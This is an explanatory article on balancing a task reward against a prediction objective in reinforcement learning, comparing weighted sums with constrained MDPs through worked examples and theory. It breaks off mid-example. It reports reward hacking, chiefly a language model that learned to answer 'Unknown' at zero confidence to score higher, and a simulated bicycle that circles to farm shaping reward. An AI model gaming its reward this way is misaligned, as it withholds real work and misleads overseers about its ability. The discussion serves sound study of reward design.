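# Constrained Markov decision processes and weighted rewards for balancing a prediction objective against a task

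## Task reward, prediction objective and the ways to combine them

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns to favour behaviour that scores well. The task reward measures how well the agent does its main job, such as winning a game or answering questions correctly. Designers often add a second objective that concerns prediction. They may want a question-answering model to state how likely its answer is to be right, or a robot to move in ways that bystanders can anticipate. The two standard ways to combine these objectives are a weighted sum and a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). A weighted sum multiplies each objective by a fixed number and adds the results into a single reward. A CMDP maximises one objective while keeping the other at or above a set threshold. The choice between these methods matters when the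 agent can do better on one objective only by doing worse on the other.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, produced a clear case of such a conflict. They trained small language models to answer questions and state a confidence c, between 0 and 1, in each answer. One of their rewards gave 1 − 2(1 − c)² for a correct answer and −2c² for a wrong one, which rewarded accuracy and penalised misjudged confidence. If a model has a 30 per cent chance of answering a question correctly and reports a confidence of 0.3, it earns −0.12 on average. If it instead writes "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, it earns 0, because the answer is certain to be wrong and the forecast is therefore perfect.

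Giving up earned a higher combined reward than trying to answer, and a version of the model Qwen 2.5 learned to do it. At the last training step, it wrote "Unknown" or similar, at confidence 0, in all eight of its attempts at one sample question. On the hardest questions in that dataset its accuracy was 9.6 per cent, against 21.0 per cent for the same model trained on correctness alone. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking, which means deliberately answering wrongly with low confidence because the combined reward favours it. The model need not intend this, since training strengthens whichever response earned more. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a language model was trained first on a reward for correct answers and then on a confidence reward alone. Its responses became very short, and in one it put its confidence at 0.003 and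 asked for more context.

### Returns and the two formulas

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to fix those probabilities, so that earlier history adds nothing. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. It may randomise, and it may take the whole history into account. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks later rewards: a reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γᵗ of its face value. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third. The return of a policy is the expected sum of its discounted rewards:

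V(r) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The expectation is over the starting state and any randomness in the environment and the policy. Answering a single question is a one-step case in which the question is the state and the response is the action.

Write r₀ for the task reward and r₁ for the prediction objective. The weighted sum, with weight w, is then

maximise V(r₀) + w V(r₁)

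and the constrained problem, with threshold θ, is

maximise V(r₀) subject to V(r₁) ≥ θ.

The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives the constrained problem in this form, for any number of extra rewards with a threshold for each. The weighted sum is practical because it turns the problem back into an ordinary MDP. The return is linear in the reward, so V(r₀) + w V(r₁) is the return of the single reward r₀ + w r₁, provided both use the same discount. Any algorithm that can train on one reward can therefore train on this one.

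The two formulas resolve a conflict between the two rewards differently, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a courier robot earns task reward for deliveries and a second reward for moving in ways that pedestrians can predict, and it has four policies to choose from.

| Policy | Task return V(r₀) | Prediction return V(r₁) |
|---|---|---|
| Weave through the crowd | 10 | 0 |
| Keep to one lane | 7 | 6 |
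| Creep along the wall | 2 | 8 |
| Keep to one lane but stop at random | 5 | 3 |

Stopping at random is never the best policy at any weight, because keeping to the lane without stopping does better on both objectives. The other three policies form the Pareto front. A policy is on the front if no other policy does at least as well on both objectives and better on one.

In the weighted sum, w is an exchange rate between the objectives. The robot weaves when w is below 0.5, keeps to its lane when w is between 0.5 and 2.5, and creeps along the wall when w is above 2.5. A designer who sets w to 3 therefore accepts a task return of 2, quite possibly without realising it. The threshold θ sets a minimum level of predictability and involves no exchange rate. With θ = 6, the robot keeps to its lane. Policies that score below 6 are ruled out however many deliveries they make, and predictability above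 6 brings no further benefit. With θ = 7, the robot does best by tossing a coin before each run to choose between lane and wall. The two methods differ on randomised optima of this kind. With θ = 9, the problem has no solution.

### Four kinds of prediction objective

"Prediction objective" covers some quite different things, and several of them fit the symbol r₁ only loosely.

An agent can earn reward for forecasting its own success. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a language model output an answer and a confidence q. The model's reward was its correctness (1 for right, 0 for wrong) minus the Brier score, which is the squared difference between q and correctness. A right answer at q = 0.8 therefore earns 0.96, and a wrong answer at the same confidence earns −0.64. The aim is calibration, meaning agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of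 success. The Brier score suits this aim because it is a proper scoring rule, which means its expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one. For a given answer, the model therefore cannot gain by overstating or understating its confidence. It might still gain by switching to a worse answer whose failure is easier to forecast. Damani and colleagues raised this concern, and whether it happens depends on how heavily the Brier score is weighted relative to correctness. *RL-ARC* (2026) still uses correctness minus the Brier score.

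A designer may instead want behaviour that *others* can predict. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues, 2023) measures predictability by the entropy rate, which is the long-run average uncertainty per step about where the agent will go next given where it has been. The agents maximise a weighted sum, the discounted task return minus k times the entropy rate.

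The entropy rate is a property of the whole policy, but r₁ should be a reward for one action in one state. Jarne Ornia and colleagues therefore replace the entropy rate with the uncertainty in the environment's response to each action, which they estimate from the errors of a learned model. They prove that a deterministic policy that minimises this substitute also minimises the true entropy rate. However, the substitute ignores randomness in the policy's own choice of actions, so in a deterministic environment it is zero for every policy, even one that picks its actions at random.

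*Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) takes a similar approach, with a weight α, and acknowledges that a preference for simple behaviour can harm performance on tasks that require complex, unpredictable behaviour. For instance, a pursuer will presumably catch less if its quarry can predict what it will do.

Exploration bonuses reverse the sign of the prediction objective and reward the agent for reaching states that it predicts *badly*, because these tend to be unfamiliar and may lead to task reward that the agent has not yet found. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, built the bonus from two neural networks. One has fixed random weights and turns each observation into a list of numbers. The other trains on the agent's experience to reproduce those numbers. Its squared error is the bonus, which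 is high in places unlike those the agent has visited and lower in familiar ones.

Predicting the output of a fixed network is meant to avoid the "noisy-TV" problem. An agent rewarded for failing to predict the next observation can keep collecting reward by watching a screen of static, since static never becomes predictable. A fixed network always gives the same output for the same input, so the prediction error can shrink with practice. As it shrinks, r₁ changes, and a weight that works early in training may not work later. Burda and colleagues divided the bonus by a running estimate of the spread of its returns to keep it on a steady scale. The value of w means little without some such convention, because multiplying r₁ by ten has the same effect as multiplying w by ten.

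The last kind of objective is the likelihood of a predictive model that the agent learns along with its policy, meaning the probability that the model assigns to the observed data. In *POPCORN*, Futoma, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2020) wanted to learn treatment policies for intensive-care patients from past records, using a model simple enough for clinicians to inspect. They compute the policy by planning in the model, so the same parameters determine both how well the model predicts and how well the policy treats patients.

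Predicting well and doing the task well can require different models, as Futoma and colleagues showed in a toy problem with two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Each time the agent listens, it receives two numbers: a noisy clue to the safe door, and a less noisy number that has nothing to do with the doors. Describing both properly takes four hidden states, but the model has only two. Likelihood is higher when the model uses them to describe the irrelevant number, because that number is less noisy. The model then forecasts its observations well but is of little help in choosing a door. In their plots of policy value against likelihood, fitting the model first and planning afterwards gave worse policies than optimising both together, while optimising policy value alone gave worse models.

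### Which objective to constrain

The constrained formula above puts the task first, with a threshold on prediction. Futoma and colleagues wrote theirs the other way round. They maximise the likelihood subject to the policy's value reaching a minimum, which a domain expert might set, and they explain that "we will not accept poor decision-making". In the symbols used here, that is

maximise V(r₁) subject to V(r₀) ≥ θ

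with the model's likelihood standing in for V(r₁).

The designer can count on a minimum level of whichever quantity has the threshold. If the threshold is on prediction, the agent gets the best task return still available, which may be very low. When the courier's designer requires a predictability of 8, the robot creeps along the wall and its task return is 2. If the threshold is on the task, the designer knows the worst task return in advance, and the agent maximizes the prediction objective within that limit. At a task threshold of 7, the courier keeps to its lane and achieves a predictability of 6. Putting the threshold on the task is the better choice for a designer whose main worry is an agent that predicts well but does its job badly.

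Both guarantees hold when the problem is solved as written, which is often not the case in practice. Futoma and colleagues found the constrained problem hard to solve directly, so they replaced the threshold with a fixed weight on the policy's value and tried five weights in each setting. Their experiments therefore tested a weighted sum inspired by the constrained problem. They also worked from old records, so they had to estimate the policy's value without running the policy. A threshold on that value would be only as reliable as the estimate.

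*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) sets the task threshold as high as possible. The agent maximises task reward plus an exploration bonus, subject to earning as much task reward as the best policy that pursues task reward alone. If the constraint is met exactly, the bonus can only break ties between policies that are already optimal at the task. The best attainable task return isn't known beforehand, so the method trains a second policy on task reward alone and uses its return as a reference, which changes as that policy learns. When the policy trained on both rewards falls behind the reference, the multiplier, an adjustable weight on the constraint, rises and shifts training back towards the task.

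### What counts as a poor policy

A combination of objectives yields a poor policy when its task return is lower than training on the task reward alone would have given. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a map that has easily reached task rewards at the top and a long unexplored corridor along the bottom. An agent that earns a bonus for novelty can follow the corridor, collecting the bonus but none of the task rewards, and so earn a lower task return than it would have without the bonus.

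A second objective's effect on the task should be judged against the policy that training on the task reward alone would have produced, which may be well short of the best possible policy. A second objective can raise the task return only because real training gets stuck before reaching the optimum. If training always found the optimum, adding the objective could at best do no harm. Chen and colleagues found that adding an exploration bonus far outperformed training on the game score alone in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare, but hurt performance in *James Bond*.

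Even with a fixed reward function, an evaluation can depend on whether reward is measured per episode or per time step. Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested their method on a simulated highway, where the agent earns reward for keeping up a desired speed and loses reward for collisions. With k = 0.5, the agents slowed down and stopped overtaking. Their reward per episode rose from 18.9 to 21.0 because cautious driving made the episodes longer, but their reward per time step fell from about 0.77 to 0.71. Whether that is a poor policy depends on whether the task was to get through the episode without crashing or to travel quickly.

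Similarly, the models' policy of answering "Unknown" was poor by the standard of the task reward, which counted that answer as wrong. But a user might well prefer "Unknown" to a guess, because Tan and colleagues had removed some of the source texts at random, which made certain questions very hard to answer.

Finally, the baseline can fail. When Tan and colleagues trained another model, Qwen 3, on mathematics problems, the reward that had caused the hacking gave an accuracy of 69 per cent, against 45 per cent for correctness alone. But more than half of the correctness-only model's outputs broke the required format, so the difference can't simply be credited to the confidence term.

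## Theory: which policies a weighted sum can and cannot select

At a predictability threshold of 7, the made-up courier robot did best by tossing a coin to choose between keeping to its lane and creeping along the wall. No weight makes that policy the unique optimum. The same thing happens in CMDPs generally, and the geometric explanation starts with describing a policy by how the agent divides its time.

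### Returns and the linear programme

The occupancy measure x(s, a) of a policy is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a:

x(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Multiplying each share by the reward for that state and action, and adding up, gives the return, apart from the same factor:

(1 − γ) V(r) = Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

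The return is therefore linear in x. If one policy's occupancy measure lies halfway between those of two others, its task return and prediction return also lie halfway between theirs.

Not every list of shares belongs to a policy, because an agent can only be in a state if it started there or moved there. With μ(s) for the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a′) for the probability of reaching s after taking action a′ in s′, the shares must satisfy one flow constraint per state:

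Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′)

The last sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′. The left side is the time spent in s, and the right side counts starts in s and arrivals to it. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Csaba Szepesvári shows that any non-negative x that satisfies these equations is the occupancy measure of some policy. One such policy chooses action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x(s, b) over all actions b. This policy needs no memory of earlier steps, so an agent can ignore its history and still achieve any occupancy measure that a policy with memory could.

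The constrained problem now becomes a linear programme, meaning the maximisation of a linear function under linear constraints:

maximise Σ x(s, a) r₀(s, a)

subject to Σ x(s, a) r₁(s, a) ≥ (1 − γ) θ,

the flow constraint for every state s,

and x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every s and a.

Each further threshold adds one constraint to the linear programme. Standard software solves such programmes quickly, but it needs the transition probabilities and a complete list of states, which nobody has for a language model or a robot in a crowd. For such systems, the linear programme is mainly useful for showing what an exact solution would look like.

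### Corners and edges

Linear constraints enclose a convex shape with flat sides, so the task and prediction returns of all possible policies, plotted as points in the plane, fill a convex polygon. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) proves that deterministic policies reach all the polygon's corners if every state has some chance of being the starting state. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) proves the corresponding result for long-run averages instead of discounted sums.

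Policies with the same weighted sum V(r₀) + w V(r₁) lie on a straight line whose slope depends on w. Moving the line outward increases the sum, so the maximum is where the line last touches the polygon. This is nearly always a single corner, but if the line is parallel to the edge it last touches, every policy on that edge attains the maximum.

The courier's Pareto front runs from (10, 0) through (7, 6) to (2, 8), with the task return given first. Its two edges correspond to the weights at which the robot changes policy, 0.5 and 2.5. The best attainable weighted sum is 10 when w is below 0.5, 7 + 6w between 0.5 and 2.5, and 2 + 8w above 2.5. Plotted against w, this is a convex curve made of straight segments, and *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the same pattern holds in general. If a designer raises w in small steps from just above 0.5,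 the policy stays the same until w passes 2.5, when the task return drops from 7 to 2.

A threshold θ instead cuts the polygon at height θ. When θ = 7, the cut crosses the edge between lane and wall at (4.5, 7), which is the return of the coin toss.

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the set of achievable returns is convex if policies may randomise, so every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum. Researchers had long thought the set was irregular in shape and blamed that for the failure of weighted sums to find some of these policies. Weighted sums miss them because a policy on an edge of the set ties for the maximum with every other policy on that edge. Almost every weight leads to a corner, so it misses almost all Pareto-optimal pairs of returns, which lie between corners.

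Neighbouring corners of the front differ in the action taken in a single state, so the agent needs to randomise only in that state to reach a point on the edge between them. More generally, Szepesvári reports from the textbook theory that a CMDP with n thresholds always has an optimal policy that randomises in at most n states.

The probability to use in that state is not simply the desired mixture of returns, because the two neighbouring policies may visit the state at different rates. Suppose policy A spends 10 per cent of its time there and policy B 40 per cent, and the designer wants returns halfway between theirs. The formula that Luo and Pappas derive gives A's action a probability of

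0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.2

The loss from settling for a corner depends on the length of the edges. If thousands of states each contribute a little to the returns, the front may consist of many short edges, and some corner will then lie close to any threshold. Edges are long when one decision accounts for much of the return, and they can be long when many states switch action at the same weight. The one-state rule of Li, Ju and Shroff holds for almost all rewards and transition probabilities, but not necessarily when numbers coincide exactly, as they easily could in hand-written rewards full of zeros and ones.

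### A two-state example

Szepesvári gives an example with two states, left and right, that is small enough to solve by hand. In the left state, the agent can stay, which earns 0 under both rewards, or move right, which earns +1 in task reward and −1 in the second reward. In the right state, it can only stay, which earns +1 under both. The discount factor γ is 0, so only the first step's rewards count.

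Let the agent start on the left with probability 0.75, and let the threshold on the second return be 0. If p is the probability that an agent in the left state stays there, the two returns are

V(r₀) = 0.75 (1 − p) + 0.25 = 1 − 0.75p

V(r₁) = −0.75 (1 − p) + 0.25 = 0.75p − 0.5

The task return falls as p rises, so the agent should stay only as often as the threshold requires. That gives p = 2/3, a task return of 0.5 and a second return of 0.

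Now replace the threshold with a weight. The weighted sum is

V(r₀) + w V(r₁) = 1 − 0.5w + 0.75 (w − 1) p

When w is below 1, the sum falls as p rises, so the agent should always move. When w is above 1, it should always stay. At w = 1, the term with p vanishes, so every policy scores 0.5.

| Problem | Probability of staying left | Task return | Second return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0 on the second return | 2/3 | 0.5 | 0 |
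| Weighted sum, w below 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Weighted sum, w above 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Weighted sum, w = 1 | anything from 0 to 1 | 0.25 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.25 |

A weight below 1 selects a policy that violates the threshold, while a weight above 1 selects one that satisfies it by more than necessary but earns half the constrained agent's task return.

### Why the right multiplier does not give the right policy

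The usual way to handle a threshold is to attach a multiplier λ to it and look at

V(r₀) + λ (V(r₁) − θ)

This expression now subtracts λ for each unit of shortfall below the threshold. In the two-state example, the correct multiplier is λ = 1, which makes the expression's maximum value 0.5, the same as the best task return under the constraint. Knowing this multiplier does not guarantee that a designer can get the constrained optimum by training an agent on the single reward r₀ + r₁.

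Szepesvári calls this the scalarization fallacy. The constrained optimum maximises r₀ + r₁, but so does every other policy. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, so a standard algorithm may well return one, and here neither deterministic policy solves the constrained problem. He compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy has the same expected winnings against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time. A player who knows the opponent's equilibrium strategy therefore gains nothing by randomising too, although an opponent who could adapt could exploit any strategy but the uniform one.

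The weighted sum is also difficult to use numerically. Lu and colleagues point out that a tiny error in the weight moves the solution to one corner or the other, and that even with the exact weight, an algorithm may return any point on the edge. Breaking the tie correctly requires going back to the threshold and finding the tied policy that just meets it. Algorithms that adjust the multiplier during training face the same tie and don't always resolve it.

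These problems don't arise when the threshold falls on a corner, and the designer then needs only a rough idea of the weight. With a threshold of 0.25 in the two-state example, the constrained optimum is to stay every time, and any weight above 1 gives that policy. The courier's threshold of 6 also falls on a corner.

The constrained solution depends on where the agent starts, a weakness the weighted sum lacks. If the probability of starting on the left is b, with b at least 0.5, the best p is 2 − 1/b. An agent tuned to b = 0.75 stays two thirds of the time. If b later rises to 0.9 and the agent keeps its old policy, its second return falls below the threshold, to −0.2. The optimum of a weighted sum needs no retuning, because in an ordinary MDP one policy is best from every starting state. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) shows that, under its assumptions, the same holds in lexicographic MDPs,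 which rank the objectives in strict order of priority and set no threshold.

A threshold on a return constrains an average over runs, so easy starts can make up for hard ones. At the constrained optimum with b = 0.75, runs that start on the left have a second return of −1/3 and runs that start on the right have +1. Language-model training relies on the same kind of averaging. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, first state a limit on the harmfulness of every possible response, then relax it to a limit on expected harmfulness because the original problem is too hard to solve with neural networks. A model held to an average level of calibration could likewise be very well calibrated on easy questions and poorly calibrated on hard ones.

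### When the agent may not randomise

Designers often have good reason to rule out randomised policies. Szepesvári notes that a website that chooses at random how to treat each customer is hard to explain or audit, and *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. The objection seems even stronger when the second objective is predictability. A courier that tosses a coin to choose between lane and wall moves predictably in either mode, but pedestrians don't know which mode to expect.

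Requiring a deterministic policy can greatly reduce the task return. In the two-state example with a threshold of 0, the only deterministic policy that meets the threshold is to stay every time, which lowers the task return from 0.5 to 0.25. If the threshold is −0.49, a randomised agent needs to stay only once in 75 times and has a task return of 0.99. A deterministic agent must still stay every time, so its task return remains 0.25, the lowest possible in this problem.

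Without randomness, the achievable returns are separate points, and the Pareto front has gaps. Suppose the courier gains a fifth option, a quiet side street with a task return of 4 and a predictability of 7. No other deterministic option beats it on both counts, so it is Pareto-optimal. But no weight selects it, because it lies just below the line from lane to wall, which passes through (4.5, 7). At w = 2.5 the side street scores 21.5, while lane and wall both score 22. Changing the weight in either direction widens the lead of one of them over the side street. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) illustrates the same failure in a one-state problem.

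A threshold can select a policy in the gap. With θ = 7 and no randomising, the courier takes the side street and gets a task return of 4. With a weighted sum, a weight below 2.5 gives a policy that misses the threshold, and a weight above 2.5 gives a task return of only 2. Constraints therefore have an advantage over weighted sums even without randomisation.

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* instead recommends Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. For the courier, the ideal point is (10, 8), the best value of each objective separately. If shortfalls in predictability count five times as heavily, the larger of the two weighted shortfalls is 6 for the side street, 8 for the wall and 10 for the lane, so the method selects the side street. However, the larger of two shortfalls is not the return of any sum of the two rewards, so the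 designer can no longer use an ordinary MDP algorithm.

Checking whether some deterministic policy meets a set of thresholds is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it quickly in all cases unless P = NP. Eugene Feinberg's proof, retold by Szepesvári, turns the Hamiltonian cycle problem into a CMDP. That problem is to decide whether a network of one-way streets has a round trip that visits every junction exactly once.

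Make each junction a state and each outgoing street an action. Pay a reward of 1 whenever the agent leaves a chosen home junction, and nothing otherwise. A deterministic policy always takes the same street out of a given junction, so starting from home it either never comes back or comes back every m steps. In the second case its return is

1 + γᵐ + γ²ᵐ + … = 1 / (1 − γᵐ)

This number is different for each m. With four junctions and γ = 1/2, a full tour has m = 4 and a return of 16/15, while a loop through three junctions has a return of 8/7. Two thresholds, one on the reward and one on its negative, can force the return to equal 16/15. A deterministic policy that meets both thresholds exists if and only if the network has a Hamiltonian cycle.

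A single threshold on a prediction objective is easier to check, because one can train on that objective alone and see how high its return gets. Finding the best task return under the threshold is still hard. In the street network, suppose the threshold requires a return of at least 16/15 and the task reward is the negative of the home reward. The best task return is then −16/15 exactly when a Hamiltonian cycle exists, so finding the best task return would also determine whether such a cycle exists.

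These results concern exact solutions. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* gives an algorithm that comes as close to the optimum as desired in time polynomial in the problem size and the required accuracy. This settled a question that had been open for nearly 25 years. With randomised policies and a common discount factor, the linear programme avoids the difficulty. Another result of Feinberg's shows that feasibility can be NP-hard again if the objectives have different discount factors, so a designer should be wary of discounting prediction and task rewards differently.

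### Weights too small to change the task

If the second objective has little enough influence, the weighted sum cannot lead the agent away from the task. A short argument shows how little is enough. Suppose every deterministic policy that is not optimal for the task falls short of the best task return V* by at least D, and the second return varies by at most B across all policies. Let π* be a task-optimal policy and π a deterministic policy that is not. Then the weighted sum for π is at most

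(V* − D) + w (V(r₁) under π* + B)

The sum for π* is V* + w (V(r₁) under π*), which is larger whenever wB is less than D. Any weight below D/B therefore still selects the task optimum. Randomising does not change this, because the maximum over a polygon is always reached at corners or at mixtures of tied corners.

In the two-state example, D and B are both 0.75, so the bound is 1, which is exactly where the policy switches. For the courier, D is 3 and B is 8, so the bound guarantees safety below 0.375. The policy actually switches at 0.5, because the new policy has a predictability of 6, not 8. B grows with the scale of r₁, so the bound adjusts to that scale.

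*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) gives a bound on how much the reward can change at each step without changing the optimal policy. The action gap of a state is the amount by which the best action there beats the second best, counting all future reward. If the gap is at least ι in every state, then changing the reward by less than ι(1 − γ)/2 at each step leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The bound includes 1 − γ because a small change at every step can add up to 1/(1 − γ) times as much over the long run, and it divides by 2 because the change may raise the value of one action while lowering that of another. With a gap of 0.1, γ = 0.99 and a second reward between −1 and 1, the guarantee covers only weights below 0.0005.

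Such bounds become very small in large problems, because D is the loss from the least harmful mistake, and among millions of states there is probably a rarely visited one where the wrong action loses almost no return. But exceeding the bound may then reduce task return only slightly. According to *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a bounded perturbation can change the optimal action only in states with a small action gap, so as w increases, the optimal action changes first in states where the best actions are nearly tied. The total task loss is also never more than wB, because a policy that maximises the weighted sum gives up task return only if the weighted second objective increases by at least as much, and it can increase by at most wB.

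With a weight below D/B, the second objective only breaks ties between policies that are equally good at the task. Chen and colleagues' constraint has the same effect if training meets it exactly. A designer who wants to trade task performance for greater predictability needs a weight above D/B.

The argument also assumes that training finds the optimum. An agent that has not yet found any task reward cannot tell good policies from bad ones, so its D is effectively zero. Any positive weight on the second objective then means that objective determines what the agent does, which can help or hurt its performance on the task.

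### Potential-based shaping

One kind of added reward is harmless at any weight. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied shaping rewards, which designers add to guide an agent while it learns. They assign each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and pay the agent for the change in potential when it moves from s to s′:

F(s, a, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

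When the shaping rewards F are discounted by γᵗ and summed over a whole run, their terms cancel in pairs. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on, until only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent cannot influence its starting state, so shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount and preserves the ranking of all policies, including near-optimal ones. Multiplying F by a weight only rescales the potential, so the ranking stays the same however large the weight is. Without discounting, the same identity holds for tasks that are sure to end, provided the final state has a potential of zero.

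Rewarding progress directly is much riskier. Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gains 100 on reaching its goal. If a designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal, a step forward gains 2 points and a step back loses 1. The bicycle can then go back and forth forever, gaining 1 point per round trip, and eventually collect more than the 100 points. The slides quote a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm with this kind of failure, in which a simulated bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. A potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal fixes the reward, because the bicycle now loses the 3 points again when it steps back, so each round trip loses 2 points overall.

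The guarantee is of limited use for prediction objectives, because most of them do not have this form. The shaping return is the same whatever the agent does, so it cannot favour calibrated or predictable policies. In one-step question answering, a potential-based reward could depend on the question but not on the response, and a confidence score has to depend on the response. Shaping can still change the speed of learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent whose initial value estimates include the potential makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards. A prediction could therefore be useful as the potential. Klassen notes that the optimal value function would be an ideal choice, so a forecast of future task reward is a natural candidate.

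### Penalties that make the optimum unique

The scalarization fallacy depends on ties, and a suitable extra term removes them. If the designer adds a strictly concave function of the policy to the objective, such as the entropy of the action probabilities, a mixture of two different policies scores higher than the average of their scores. Two policies therefore cannot tie for best, because their mixture would beat both. Lu and colleagues proved that with a strongly concave term, a slightly stricter condition, each set of positive weights has a single best pair of returns. They also showed that this pair moves continuously as the weights change, and that suitable weights reach every point on the new front, which is curved where the old one had flat edges.

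In language-model training the extra term is usually a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's response probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. The penalty has a coefficient β. For a prompt x and response y, the best policy for a given multiplier λ is then

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( (r₀ + λ r₁) / β ) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, state this formula for any number of rewards and thresholds. If some policy meets the thresholds with room to spare, a correct multiplier exists, and the constrained optimum maximises the penalised sum at that multiplier. Since the maximiser is unique, knowing the multiplier now does give the right policy.

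The two-state example shows the difference. Let the reference policy choose between staying and moving with equal probability, and apply the penalty in the left state. The best probability of staying is

p = 1 / (1 + exp( (1 − w) / β ))

The constrained solution, p = 2/3, requires w = 1 + β ln 2, which is about 1.069 when β = 0.1. At this weight, no other policy does as well. The penalty also reduces the effect of small errors in the weight. If the weight is too high by 0.01, p rises from 0.67 to only 0.69 with β = 0.1, but to 0.84 with β = 0.01. As β shrinks towards zero, the smooth curve of p against w becomes a jump again.

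A larger penalty makes the weight easier to set but changes the problem more. Lu and colleagues saw this trade-off when they trained a simulated one-legged hopping robot with an entropy bonus at strengths of 0.02, 0.07, 0.2 and 0.8. Stronger bonuses made learning faster and more stable, but at 0.8 the final performance dropped. An entropy bonus also rewards random behaviour, which conflicts with a second objective of being predictable. A KL penalty towards a predictable reference policy would avoid that conflict.

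The uniqueness result applies when one can choose the response probabilities freely. A language model computes them from shared parameters, and the objective is no longer concave in those parameters, as Li and colleagues (2026) note. Training may therefore stop at a policy other than the unique optimum, even with the correct multiplier.

Having a unique best policy also doesn't protect the task from a badly chosen weight. In Tan and colleagues' reward, a model with a 30 per cent chance of being right earned 0.12 more on average by writing "Unknown" than by answering honestly. Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of writing "Unknown" rather than such an answer by exp(0.12/β), which is about 3 when β is 0.1 and about 160,000 when β is 0.01. A strong penalty would keep the model close to its earlier tendency to try to answer, but "Unknown"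 would still earn a higher combined reward on average.

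## Theory: whether any single reward can replace a constraint

No weighted sum of the two original rewards makes the courier's coin toss between lane and wall the only optimal choice, and neither would a new reward designed to replace them, because under any reward for states and actions, the coin toss is optimal only if the lane and the wall are too. The dispute is over whether this is an argument against single rewards or against constraints.

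### The reward hypothesis and its axioms

In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that all "goals and purposes" amount to maximising the expected total of one numerical reward. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári concluded from the behaviour of CMDPs that the hypothesis appears limiting when a problem includes thresholds on returns.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, replied by working out which goals the hypothesis holds for. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories (finite sequences of observations and actions). They prove that one reward can represent such a preference if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms.

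Four of these come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. Completeness requires a preference or indifference between any two distributions. Transitivity rules out circular preferences. Independence requires that mixing two options with a third in the same proportion leaves their order unchanged. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to the same flip with a banana in place of the apple. Continuity requires that if, say, the apple is best and the chocolate worst, some gamble between them must be exactly as good as the banana.

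A preference that satisfies these four axioms assigns a utility to every history, and the reward for a step can be the change in utility it brings. But that reward may depend on everything that happened earlier. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, ensures that the reward can be Markov, meaning that it depends only on the latest step. Under this axiom, adding a step t before two continuations multiplies the strength of any preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, which becomes the discount. Earlier steps can therefore weaken a preference about the future but cannot reverse it.

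### A constraint that breaks independence and continuity

Bowling and colleagues show with a small example that a CMDP can break two of the axioms. An agent chooses L or R twice, and the four possible histories pay these totals:

| History | Task reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

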